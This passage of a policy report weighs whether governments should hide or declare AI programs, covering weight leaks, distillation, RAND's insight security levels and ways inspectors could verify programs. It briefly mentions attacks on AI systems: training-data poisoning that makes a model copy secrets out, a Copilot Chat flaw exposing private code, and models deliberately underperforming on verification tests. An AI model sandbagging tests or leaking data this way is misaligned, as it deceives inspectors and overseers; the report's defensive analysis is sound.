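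Weights have leaked too, though no known leak was a theft by a state. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which a model among the best of its time leaked permanently, and it cites leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had let the weights leave its control, and the recipients knew that the model existed.

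The largest recorded campaigns have copied models' abilities through distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the NSA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the companies spread their requests across pools of accounts and sent them through resellers that hid their origin. The agencies assess that the Chinese government probably knew.

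China rejects the accusation. According to CNN, its embassy in Washington called the American claims about distillation a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called such accusations unfounded. The agencies' account is therefore one government's allegation against a rival's companies, although Anthropic has separately reported that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a limit on each customer would not have stopped them.

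A state that kept its model in-house would not have to hide the program to prevent this copying, because people cannot query a model just because they know it exists. A secret sponsor that sold the same model through a company would have gained no protection from the secrecy. The advisory recommends stricter identity checks, closer monitoring, and deliberately varied or weakened answers to suspicious customers, none of which requires hiding the program.

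In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's attempts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their warning was general and did not identify a particular theft that could be used to test whether concealment works. *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the main routes for theft were hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and commercial investment.

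Hiding a program would help somewhat against each of Shedd's routes. For example, a spy can't propose a joint research project to a laboratory they don't know exists. But a declared program can turn down foreign partners and investors. It still needs the other defenses against hackers and recruited staff.

Public cases are a biased sample of thefts. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The cases also come from companies that openly sell AI, so they don't reveal how many attacks a hidden program might have avoided. Still, they show that insiders, authorized recipients and paying customers can take a great deal without first having to discover anything hidden.

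### What being unknown is worth

The best argument for concealing a program is that it reduces the number of attempts to steal its weights. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one theft is about 64%. If concealment cut the number of attempts to five, that chance would fall to about 23%. If better security instead cut the success rate per attempt to 1%, the chance over 20 attempts would be about 18%. Doing both would lower it to about 5%.

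The numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a state learns from its failures. Still, if concealment kept attackers away, it could be as valuable as a large improvement in security. It could also change the kind of attack the program faces. Even the most capable states have only a handful of top-priority operations, so a program that was not among their targets might need only SL4. A public announcement that the government was building the world's most powerful AI could make the program one of those targets.

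How much an announcement raises the risk of an attack depends on what rivals already believe. According to CNN, Google's threat intelligence group reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI assets, including model weights. A government program that relies on the leading companies' models would face the same attackers from the beginning. Admitting that the program exists might therefore add little risk, but announcing a dramatic new ability could add a lot. Thiergart expects the incentive for rivals to sabotage each other to rise steeply as AI systems begin to automate AI research, because the victim might never catch up. If a government announced that its program had reached that point, rivals would know when to attack.

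Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz provides evidence both for and against hiding a program. Iran built it in secret until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. Some years later, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel damaged its centrifuges, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. The sabotage came after the exposure, which fits the idea that an unknown target is safer, but Iran could not keep the plant secret for as long as it needed to.

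A large AI site would be at least as hard to hide, given its energy use. A small site that only runs a copy of the finished model is easier to hide because it needs far fewer chips and much less power than a training site. It could fit inside an ordinary data center without drawing attention. A state could keep that copy's location secret while openly admitting that the model exists.

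## Whether research methods can stay secret in a visible program

A training method can be easier to steal than a model's weights, because a thief may only need a conversation with someone who knows it, instead of having to get terabytes of data out of a guarded site. This is true whether or not the state has declared the program. But methods are protected mainly by rules about what people may say and where they may go, and those rules can also keep the public from learning what the program is doing.

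### Why a cap on outgoing data does not help

A cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of weights for years, but no workable cap could stop a short description of a research method from leaking. A useful description of a new training technique might run to 80 words, or about 500 bytes. To keep that description inside for a year, an operator would have to limit the connection to one byte every 17.5 hours. At that rate, the site would need more than two months to send a 100-character sentence.

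Some methods are much larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. But 50,000 lines of 40 bytes each come to only two megabytes, which a thief could send out in less than four minutes using just 1% of a one-megabyte-per-second connection. A cap helps more when the improvement lies in a better training dataset, which can be as large as a model. Even then, a short note could explain how the developer built the dataset.

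A method's size affects how a thief can take it. Nobody can memorize 50,000 lines of code, so the thief needs a device or a network connection, both of which the program can control. But an engineer can memorize a short method. The RAND team found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, for example, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, rests on a compact idea. Experts told the team that an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call.

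### What RAND's experts feared

In July 2026, RAND extended its work on weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The report draws on a May 2025 workshop of 20 experts, half of whom met in San Francisco while the rest contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for espionage cases and possible defenses. The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for attackers of different abilities and how well defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

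Nearly all the participants were security specialists. RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge attacks than how much the defenses would slow research. The appendix that the text cites for the full scores does not contain them.

The study identifies 44 ways to steal methods. It takes 38 of them from RAND's earlier list for weights and adds six:

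- learning a method from a former employee;
- steering a friendly conversation toward secrets, which spies call elicitation;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- planting cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less protected place.

The RAND experts worried most about human sources. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and over dinner, and current or former employees can give away a method without realizing that it is confidential. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to anyone who knew the secrets. The RAND experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former staff.

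Surveillance is also more useful against methods than against weights. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of chips, vibrating from the sound. A spy could not capture terabytes of weights that way, but might overhear enough in one explanation to copy a method.

AI tools create another risk, because a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract source code from private repositories. The problem could grow as AI systems take over more of the research, because a system that works across the whole project may have access to everything that the human researchers aren't allowed to tell one another. But a project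 that needed fewer human researchers would have fewer people who could leak.

### Compartments and the five insight levels

The main defense RAND proposes is to divide the methods into compartments, so that a thief who compromises one person or computer gets only some of them. Its insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for weights. Each level assumes the operator already has the matching protection for weights, and adds measures to it.

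| Level | Examples of what it adds | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on networks and important computers | None |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures, a protected way to report security concerns | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or removable drives, background checks, monitoring for unusual behavior, protection against spying through windows | Codewords, lists of authorized people, separate nondisclosure agreements, monitored transfers |
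| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, two-person access, travel approval, publication review | Separate encryption keys, few or no shared systems |
| ISL5 | Government clearances or an equivalent, no remote work on methods, tighter travel restrictions, possibly housing on site | Physically separate facilities, separate staff and suppliers |

RAND illustrates the levels with a fictional company that has learned to train models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how the new recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends only a summary of the relevant results.

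At ISL3, someone authorized to see the recipe prepares the summary, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent material between these two compartments before. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. A security officer checks the answer, which arrives on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

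A spy who recruited Chen at ISL5 would get the summary and her own team's work, but not the recipe. Chen would also wait longer for her answer, and each follow-up question would have to go through the same process. If the best idea came from combining two teams' work, there might be nobody who could notice it.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels. RAND thinks many developers already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures in place, and that a company could reach ISL3 without changing its basic structure. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how people work and might require government help and years of preparation. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, but most from the intelligence community considered them essential against a hostile state. The experts mostly accepted that strict measures were effective and costly, but disagreed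 about whether the research methods were valuable enough to justify them.

A program does not have to protect everything at the same security level. RAND suggests that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### What the rules hide from outsiders

RAND designed these measures to stop theft, and some of them would also make a declared program harder to scrutinize.

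| Measure | Level | What outsiders could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded, soundproof rooms | ISL4 | Nothing |
| Isolated networks and separate encryption keys | ISL4 | Remote access to the research, though reviewers could still work on site |
| Review of papers, blog posts and social media | ISL4 | Technical accounts and criticism from staff |
| Monitoring of staff contacts and communications | ISL4 | Confidential sources inside the program |
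| Deliberately altered documents | ISL4 | Confidence that the documents they see are accurate |
| Travel restrictions and housing on site | ISL5 | Ordinary contact with the program's scientists |
| Access limited to people cleared by one country | ISL5 | Foreign inspectors' access to methods |
| No one working in two of the most sensitive compartments | ISL5 | Reviewers who can see how the whole system fits together |

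Publication review is a reasonable way to catch a training recipe before it appears in a paper, but it conflicts with Kokotajlo's proposal that employees be free to criticize a safety case without asking permission. A program could tell reviewers to remove methods and leave criticism alone, though the two may be hard to separate. An engineer who believes a training technique teaches models to deceive people can't explain the danger without describing something about the technique.

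Compartments create a similar problem for a program's safety reviewers. They may need to know how the training data, the model's design and the later stages of training affect one another, but ISL5 is meant to keep any one employee from having that combined knowledge. The program could exempt a few reviewers from the rule, but they would then be the most valuable people for a spy to recruit. It could instead give each reviewer one compartment to check, but then nobody might find a fault caused by how the parts interact.

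Intelligence services call these altered documents canary traps. Suppose a program gives five teams the same training recipe but changes one unimportant setting to a different value in each copy. If a rival's document later contains the fourth team's value, the leak probably came from that team. The method works even if the thief retypes the document, because the altered value gets copied with the rest of the text.

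A state that uses canary traps has to be careful about what it shows outsiders. An inspector who received an altered copy would have been given false information by a government that had promised to be open about its program. Even if the change was harmless, the inspector might reasonably wonder what else was false. The program could preserve an accurate master version and show inspectors only that. It could also rely more on another ISL4 measure, hidden marks that identify each copy without changing any facts, though a thief who paraphrased the contents would remove the marks.

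One of RAND's security measures does help with oversight. ISL2 includes a way for staff to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. Colleagues are often the first to notice when someone is copying files or ignoring the rules, and they are more likely to report it if they feel safe. An employee with a trusted channel also has less reason to take a complaint, and the technical details behind it, to a journalist.

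The reporting channel RAND describes covers security concerns. A state would have to extend it to dangerous models and unlawful uses, and let reports reach someone outside the program's management. It would also have to keep the monitoring at ISL4, which can include the content of staff messages, from exposing the people who used the channel.

### What a leak is worth

To decide how much secrecy methods deserve, a state needs some idea of what it would lose in a leak. Like Aschenbrenner, it can measure that loss in computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. If a developer's methods are a certain number of months ahead of a rival's, then:

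**Value of the lead = yearly gain ^ (months ahead ÷ 12)**

If the developer has a 12-month lead over a rival, the rival needs about 2.8 times as much computing power to match the developer. A leak of everything the developer learned during those months would eliminate that advantage.

The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and found faster gains than earlier work. Epoch AI, the research institute that led the study, puts the gain at about sixfold a year, with very wide uncertainty.

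| Lead in methods | Gain of 2 times a year | Halving every 8 months | Gain of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times the computing power | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 24 months | 4 | 8 | 36 |

At the highest rate, a two-year lead would be equivalent to 36 times as much computing power, a gap that few rivals could close by buying chips. At the lowest rate, it would be equivalent to four times as much, which a determined state might be able to afford. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in about eight months.

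The averages in the table may greatly overstate what a thief with few chips would gain from a leak. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Earlier research had put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year, but at very small scales it might be only 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also argue that a stolen recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them.

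The same paper found that a handful of improvements each made training about twice as efficient or better, while most improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Most leaks would therefore matter less than the average suggests, but a few would matter much more.

### What delayed publication preserves

A declared program could keep its methods secret for a fixed time and then publish them. With a 12-month delay, a rival that relied on its publications would stay 12 months behind. At RAND's rate, that lag would give the program an advantage of about 2.8 times in computing power. A six-month delay would reduce the advantage to about 1.7 times, but outside scientists could examine the methods six months sooner.

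This assumes that the rival learns the methods only from the publications. If someone leaks a method after three months, or the rival discovers it independently by then, the remaining nine months of delay protect little. A delay is therefore useful only until the method is published, leaked or independently discovered, whichever comes first.

Rivals may need little time to reproduce a research method when outsiders can see what a model does. RAND gives reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If rivals usually needed four months, a 12-month delay would preserve an advantage of only about 1.4 times, the same as a four-month delay. Methods that don't show in a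 model's behavior, such as a better way to filter training data, could stay secret for longer.

A secret method also loses value over time, even if nobody leaks it. Sytsma (2026) describes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* how the cost of reproducing an ability falls once someone has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Keeping methods classified for decades, as governments have done with some weapons and satellites, would mostly protect information that rivals no longer needed.

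A delay also reduces safety, because outside scientists would be studying last year's methods while the program used newer ones in its current models. They could still identify general weaknesses and check old claims against the record, but they might find a fault only after the program had started using the affected model.

### How much would leak anyway

The calculations so far treat a method as either secret or known, but a program is more likely to lose some of its methods and keep others. In its *AI 2040* plan, the AI Futures Project guesses what share of progress in methods would leak under the three regimes that allow new training: about 67% under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, and 14% under algorithmic security, where researchers may not leave the site or send information out.

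The first figure is below 100% because the plan would still hide much of the training data, and some progress consists of better data.

The AI Futures Project calls these numbers very rough and says its members are not security experts. It would like specialists to make their own forecasts, including how long the methods would take to leak. The guesses are hard to use without a time period, because a 47% leak within a month would do far more damage than the same leak spread over five years.

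They can still show roughly what is at stake. The following example is this report's own, not the AI Futures Project's. Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient in a year, and a rival gets new methods only through leaks. Because gains from successive methods multiply, the example measures leaked progress on a logarithmic scale. A rival that obtains half the progress then makes its training more efficient by a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.7, and the program keeps an advantage of the same factor.

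**Advantage kept after a year = 3 ^ (1 − share leaked)**

| Regime | Share leaked (guess) | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 1.4 times the computing power |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1.8 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2.6 |

The strictest regime preserves about 1.8 times as much advantage as the most open one. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a little over four months of growth would give a developer the same gain. That is a substantial benefit in a close race, but much less than the whole lead a country might lose if someone stole the weights of its best model.

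Algorithmic security, the strictest regime, would probably also slow research. On the logarithmic scale, the advantage depends on the program's speed multiplied by the share of progress it keeps. With these guesses, algorithmic security gives a larger advantage than filtered transparency if it slows research by less than about 38%. But if 40% of the methods leaked despite the strict rules, a 12% slowdown would cancel the benefit. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown or the leak rate for an AI program, so a state could severely restrict its researchers and still have a smaller lead as a result.

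### Whether classification suits methods better than weights

The security argument for classification is stronger for methods than for weights. An operator can protect weights largely with technical controls, which work even if an employee wants to sell the model. Encryption can protect a written method too, but not a researcher's memory of it, so the program has to choose trustworthy people, tell each of them as little as possible and give them strong reasons to keep quiet after they leave. Classification supports this with clearances, need-to-know rules and criminal penalties.

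A company can do some of the work of keeping research methods secret without the state. It can divide the research into compartments and pay people well to stay, and RAND expects companies to be able to reach ISL3 on their own. Classification adds the most at ISL4 and ISL5, where the program needs deeper vetting and protection against a foreign intelligence service. But the criminal penalties that come with classification may not deter someone who has already moved to a country that will not extradite them.

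The protection is also less complete than it can be for weights. A secret method loses value as rivals make their own discoveries, and strict rules may only delay a leak. If Ord is right that key ideas leak even from well-guarded projects, a state should expect classification to gain it months or perhaps a few years, and plan how to use that time.

Keeping methods secret disrupts research more than keeping weights secret, because a researcher who can't discuss methods with colleagues may struggle to do research at all. An ISL5 program would also exclude foreign staff from its most sensitive methods.

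Some of the classified methods would be useful for safety. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. A rival that stole the technique before its publication could have made all its later models more useful and better aligned with their developers' intentions. A classification officer might have classified the technique because it made models more useful, and outside researchers would then have found it harder to improve the technique or find its flaws.

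A state could reduce these drawbacks by classifying only the few methods that give the largest advantage. The uneven pace of progress favors this approach, but officials would have to recognize an important method early, before researchers had discussed it widely. "Attention Is All You Need," for example, presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate text. RAND also warns that protecting a few obvious secrets may not be enough, because small ideas can be very valuable and exist in many places.

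None of RAND's five security levels requires the state to hide the program. Hiding it might make its researchers harder for a foreign intelligence service to find, but they would still need the same compartments and vetting.

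## How outsiders can check a program without gaining access to its assets

When a government declares an AI program but guards its weights and methods, other states may want to check what it tells them rather than take it on trust. But giving inspectors enough access to do so may also let them steal what the government is guarding. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

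### How much access a deal needs

In their theory, inspectors need enough access to make cheating a bad bet. But they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if:

**Least access that reliably detects a breach ≤ most access the inspected state can safely allow**

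The left side depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, which leaves out the discounting of future benefits, a state keeps its promise if:

**(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c**

Here *s* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward the state loses when its cheating is discovered, *G* is what it gains from success, and *c* is the cost of trying. If *s* is 10%, *R* is 10, *c* is 1 and *G* is 50, inspectors need a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort. If *G* doubles to 100, they need an 89% chance.

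The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as the effort succeeds. That is reasonable for a state that wants to bargain with a new weapon, but a state could keep a powerful AI system secret. If success stays secret, the first *s* drops out of the formula, and the required chance of detection rises to 44% in the first example and 100% in the second.

Iraq shows what can happen when inspections threaten to reveal more than whether a country has weapons. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed them also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy American officials would have put his life at risk. Those officials took his resistance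 as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

American and Soviet negotiators dealt with the same problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The treaty they eventually agreed on allowed narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

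AI programs are hard to inspect without exposing their secrets. The same chips can run a chatbot or train a military model, so inspectors need a close look to tell which is happening, but the machines they need to examine also hold the weights and methods. Most proposals for checking AI programs rely on the fact that a computer can analyze secret data and release only the answer.

A workable inspection method does not guarantee a deal. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. In this account, states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings agree to light monitoring.

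### Two claims to check

A state that pledges to have no secret AI program is claiming that its declared program is what the state says it is and that it has no other program. Inspectors can check the first claim at a known site, but opening more sites to them cannot prove the second.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way. Their RAND working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. Under their scheme, inspectors have to establish four things:

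- the declared work happened as described;
- that work followed the agreed rules;
- the declared chips did no other large job on the side;
- the state has no large hidden stock of chips.

A state needs only one gap in verification to cheat. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three items but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center, a careful cheater would build the data center and probably escape detection. The last two items matter most for a non-secrecy pledge, because a hidden program breaks the pledge even if the declared program follows every rule.

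Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as training a frontier model. A small team that secretly ran a finished model on a few hundred chips could escape notice.

### A worked example: is this the model that passed the test?

Suppose a government says its agencies use the same model that passed a joint test for dangerous biological knowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to confirm this without showing anyone the weights.

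The method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common type is 32 bytes long, however large the file is. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash comes out completely different, and there is no known practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash. The check would work like this:

1. Both governments read and approve the program that will run the test.
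2. The owner loads its encrypted weights and the inspectors load their encrypted questions into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The hardware runs the test and calculates a hash of the weights and the code that runs the model. It releases the test result and the hash, signed with a private key stored in the chip.
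4. Months later, the chips that serve the government's agencies calculate a hash of the model and code they are running, and sign it in the same way.
5. The inspectors compare the two hashes. If they match, the agencies are using the model that passed.

The inspectors learn the test result and two 32-byte fingerprints. The owner does not see the test questions and so cannot train the model to pass them. Even if a dishonest inspector could use each yes-or-no test answer to steal one bit of the model, an inspection with 1,000 answers would leak only 1,000 bits. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it would take 16 billion inspections.

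Training methods are less safe than model weights during inspections, as they are with other kinds of theft. A 500-byte description of a training technique is 4,000 bits, so an inspector who could ask any yes-or-no question about the training code might extract it in four inspections of 1,000 questions each. Both sides therefore need to approve the questions about code as well as the length of the answers.

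The check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because an owner who extracts the key can sign a false hash. Nvidia sells chips with this kind of protection, but Scher and Thiergart note that it is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that in 2024 it worked on only one chip at a time. Related security features have a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute has nevertheless used existing hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

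A matching hash does not show that the test was any good, or that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Because any change to a model produces a new hash, inspectors also can't use the hash to distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one. Developers often adjust a model between testing and release, so they would have to repeat the test or keep a secure record of every change. Inspectors also can't learn anything from the hash about a second model on machines they have not seen.

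### Checking what the chips are doing

Other methods check how a model was trained or how a site uses its chips. The last column of the table gives Scher and Thiergart's rough ratings from late 2024 and how long they expected research and development to take.

| Method | What it examines | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | Feasibility and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison in protected hardware | Weights and code | Whether two models are the same | The weights and code | Medium, 1–4 years |
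| Partial re-running | Saved weights, data and training code | Whether the declared training took place | All of that material, if the test site is secure | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Compute accounting | Chip time and declared jobs | Whether enough chip time is missing for a hidden job | The content of the jobs | Medium, under 1 year |
| Limits on links between chips | Cables and network equipment | Whether groups of chips could train a large model together | Everything the chips compute | High, under 1 year |
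| Secure processors beside the chips | Chip activity and traffic | Whether the activity fits the declared work | The activity itself | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | What staff know | Signs of a breach | Anything outside the agreed questions | High, under 1 year |
| Chip registry | Owners and locations | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips do | High, under 1 year |

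Partial re-running tests a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random and repeat the training in a data center that both sides trust. If they start from the same weights and follow the same steps, they should end up with nearly the same result.

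The inspectors can repeat a random sample of intervals instead of the whole run. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one false interval. If it has falsified only 1%, the chance is about 39%. The developer might also invent weights and data that appear to fit together, and Baker and colleagues say further tests are needed to catch this.

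In compute accounting, inspectors check whether the declared jobs explain everything the chips did. They work out how much chip time a site had and subtract the time used by jobs they have verified. Power meters and other sensors help them estimate how hard the chips were working. At a large site, even a small error matters. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip time at a site with 100,000 chips, the remainder equals 5,000 chips working full time, which is enough for a large hidden project.

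Honest developers can also have chip time that is hard to explain. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that would need 10 trillion trillion operations without repetition might use 15 trillion trillion. An inspector has to decide whether the extra work was repetition or another job. A cheating state could also disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might make its training 20% slower so that its power use resembled that of a model answering questions, a slowdown it could easily tolerate. To make this harder, inspectors could read the code for a permitted job once while recording its power use, then watch for departures from that pattern.

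Network taps record a random sample of the data that chips send one another, and a trusted computer checks whether the sample fits the declared work. But the draft SL5 standard calls for chips to encrypt this data, and the taps can't read it without the key. A program would have to share the key with the checking equipment, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. Taps that capture all the traffic would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

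Outsiders could check a program without gaining access to its assets by verifying limits on the links between its chips. An operator could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras to make sure nobody changed them, without reading any code. The slow connections would also make it harder to steal weights. However, the limits could prevent legitimate work with images or video, and better ways to train a model over slow connections could make them ineffective.

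People can reveal things that equipment misses. Published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and both lists probably omit builders, suppliers and other staff. Inspectors could interview such people about possible breaches, using questions agreed in advance to avoid discussing research methods. Staff could also report a breach confidentially, perhaps for a reward. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a state to silence its staff.

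Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable this would be, because a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group. That group could become smaller as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Looking for a program that may not exist

Searching for secret data centers is an unreliable way to find a hidden program. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, most of which probably contain no AI chips. Satellite images can show large buildings and power equipment, and infrared images can show heat, but both are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. A state could also put its chips underground or spread them among several smaller sites that train a model together.

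Inspectors can use electricity records to find suspicious sites. Factories also use a lot of power, so a high reading would justify a visit but wouldn't prove that a site is part of an AI program. A hidden program spread over many sites might not cause a high reading at any of them.

Both reports therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new one as it leaves the factory and follow it from owner to owner. They could then ask to see a random sample. If a state has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them to a hidden site, a random sample of 1,000 has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

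That calculation covers only chips in the registry. Millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no one who had tracked them centrally. A state could also smuggle chips, make them at an undeclared plant or rent them in a country outside the agreement. Inspectors would need the cooperation of every country with a large stock of chips, and they would have to reconstruct the history of older chips from sales records, declarations and intelligence.

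A hidden program could also operate inside a declared data center. Inspectors could check the building plans for concealed rooms and use compute accounting to look for unaccounted-for chip time. Financial audits might reveal unexplained spending. A state that forged its accounts would need more people to keep the secret, and any of them might reveal it.

Intelligence services can look for all these signs without the suspected state's permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Luck also plays a part. Coe and Vaynman write that much of what Iraq had hidden about its nuclear and biological weapons programs came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

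Iraq also shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of evidence. By 2002 American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing weapons programs, but they assumed Iraq was good at hiding them and concluded that they existed. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no such programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible facility, at a small cost compared with war, if Saddam had been able to let them in safely. After the invasion, investigators did establish that the programs had ended.

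A hidden AI program is hard to rule out by searching, because almost any large building could hold chips. A search that found nothing would make a hidden frontier training program unlikely, especially if inspectors could account for nearly all the chips, but it could not rule out a small one. Inspectors would also have to keep lowering the number of chips that counted as suspicious, since better methods let a developer do the same work with fewer.

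### Inspectors and their equipment as a route for theft

These checks could give a rival government a chance to spy, as the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows. Equipment could be as dangerous as inspectors. Baker and colleagues warn that a sensor or network tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and some proposals would put such devices beside millions of chips.

One proposal is for all parties to help develop and use the same simple, published designs for inspection devices. The inspected state could watch the devices being made, scan them for additions and take a random sample apart. It could also keep them disconnected from the internet so that they could not send secrets out or receive an order to damage the site. The inspecting state would need its own protection against tampering, such as seals that show whether someone has opened a device.

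For checks that use the weights, Baker and colleagues propose a small data center with divided control. The inspecting state supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the outer room, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and searches people as they leave. Its secrets can enter the inner room, but it decides how much information comes out. Someone might still bribe a guard, though a state already runs that risk in its own data centers.

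Human inspectors can usually investigate more flexibly than a fixed test, but they remember what they see. The on-site auditors in *AI 2040* would pose the same problem. Nuclear inspectors work under escort, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI inspectors with access to code could live on site and have limited contact with home. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of this work, because operators could erase the systems' memories afterwards. Both governments would first have to trust the system, which could have flaws that neither had found.

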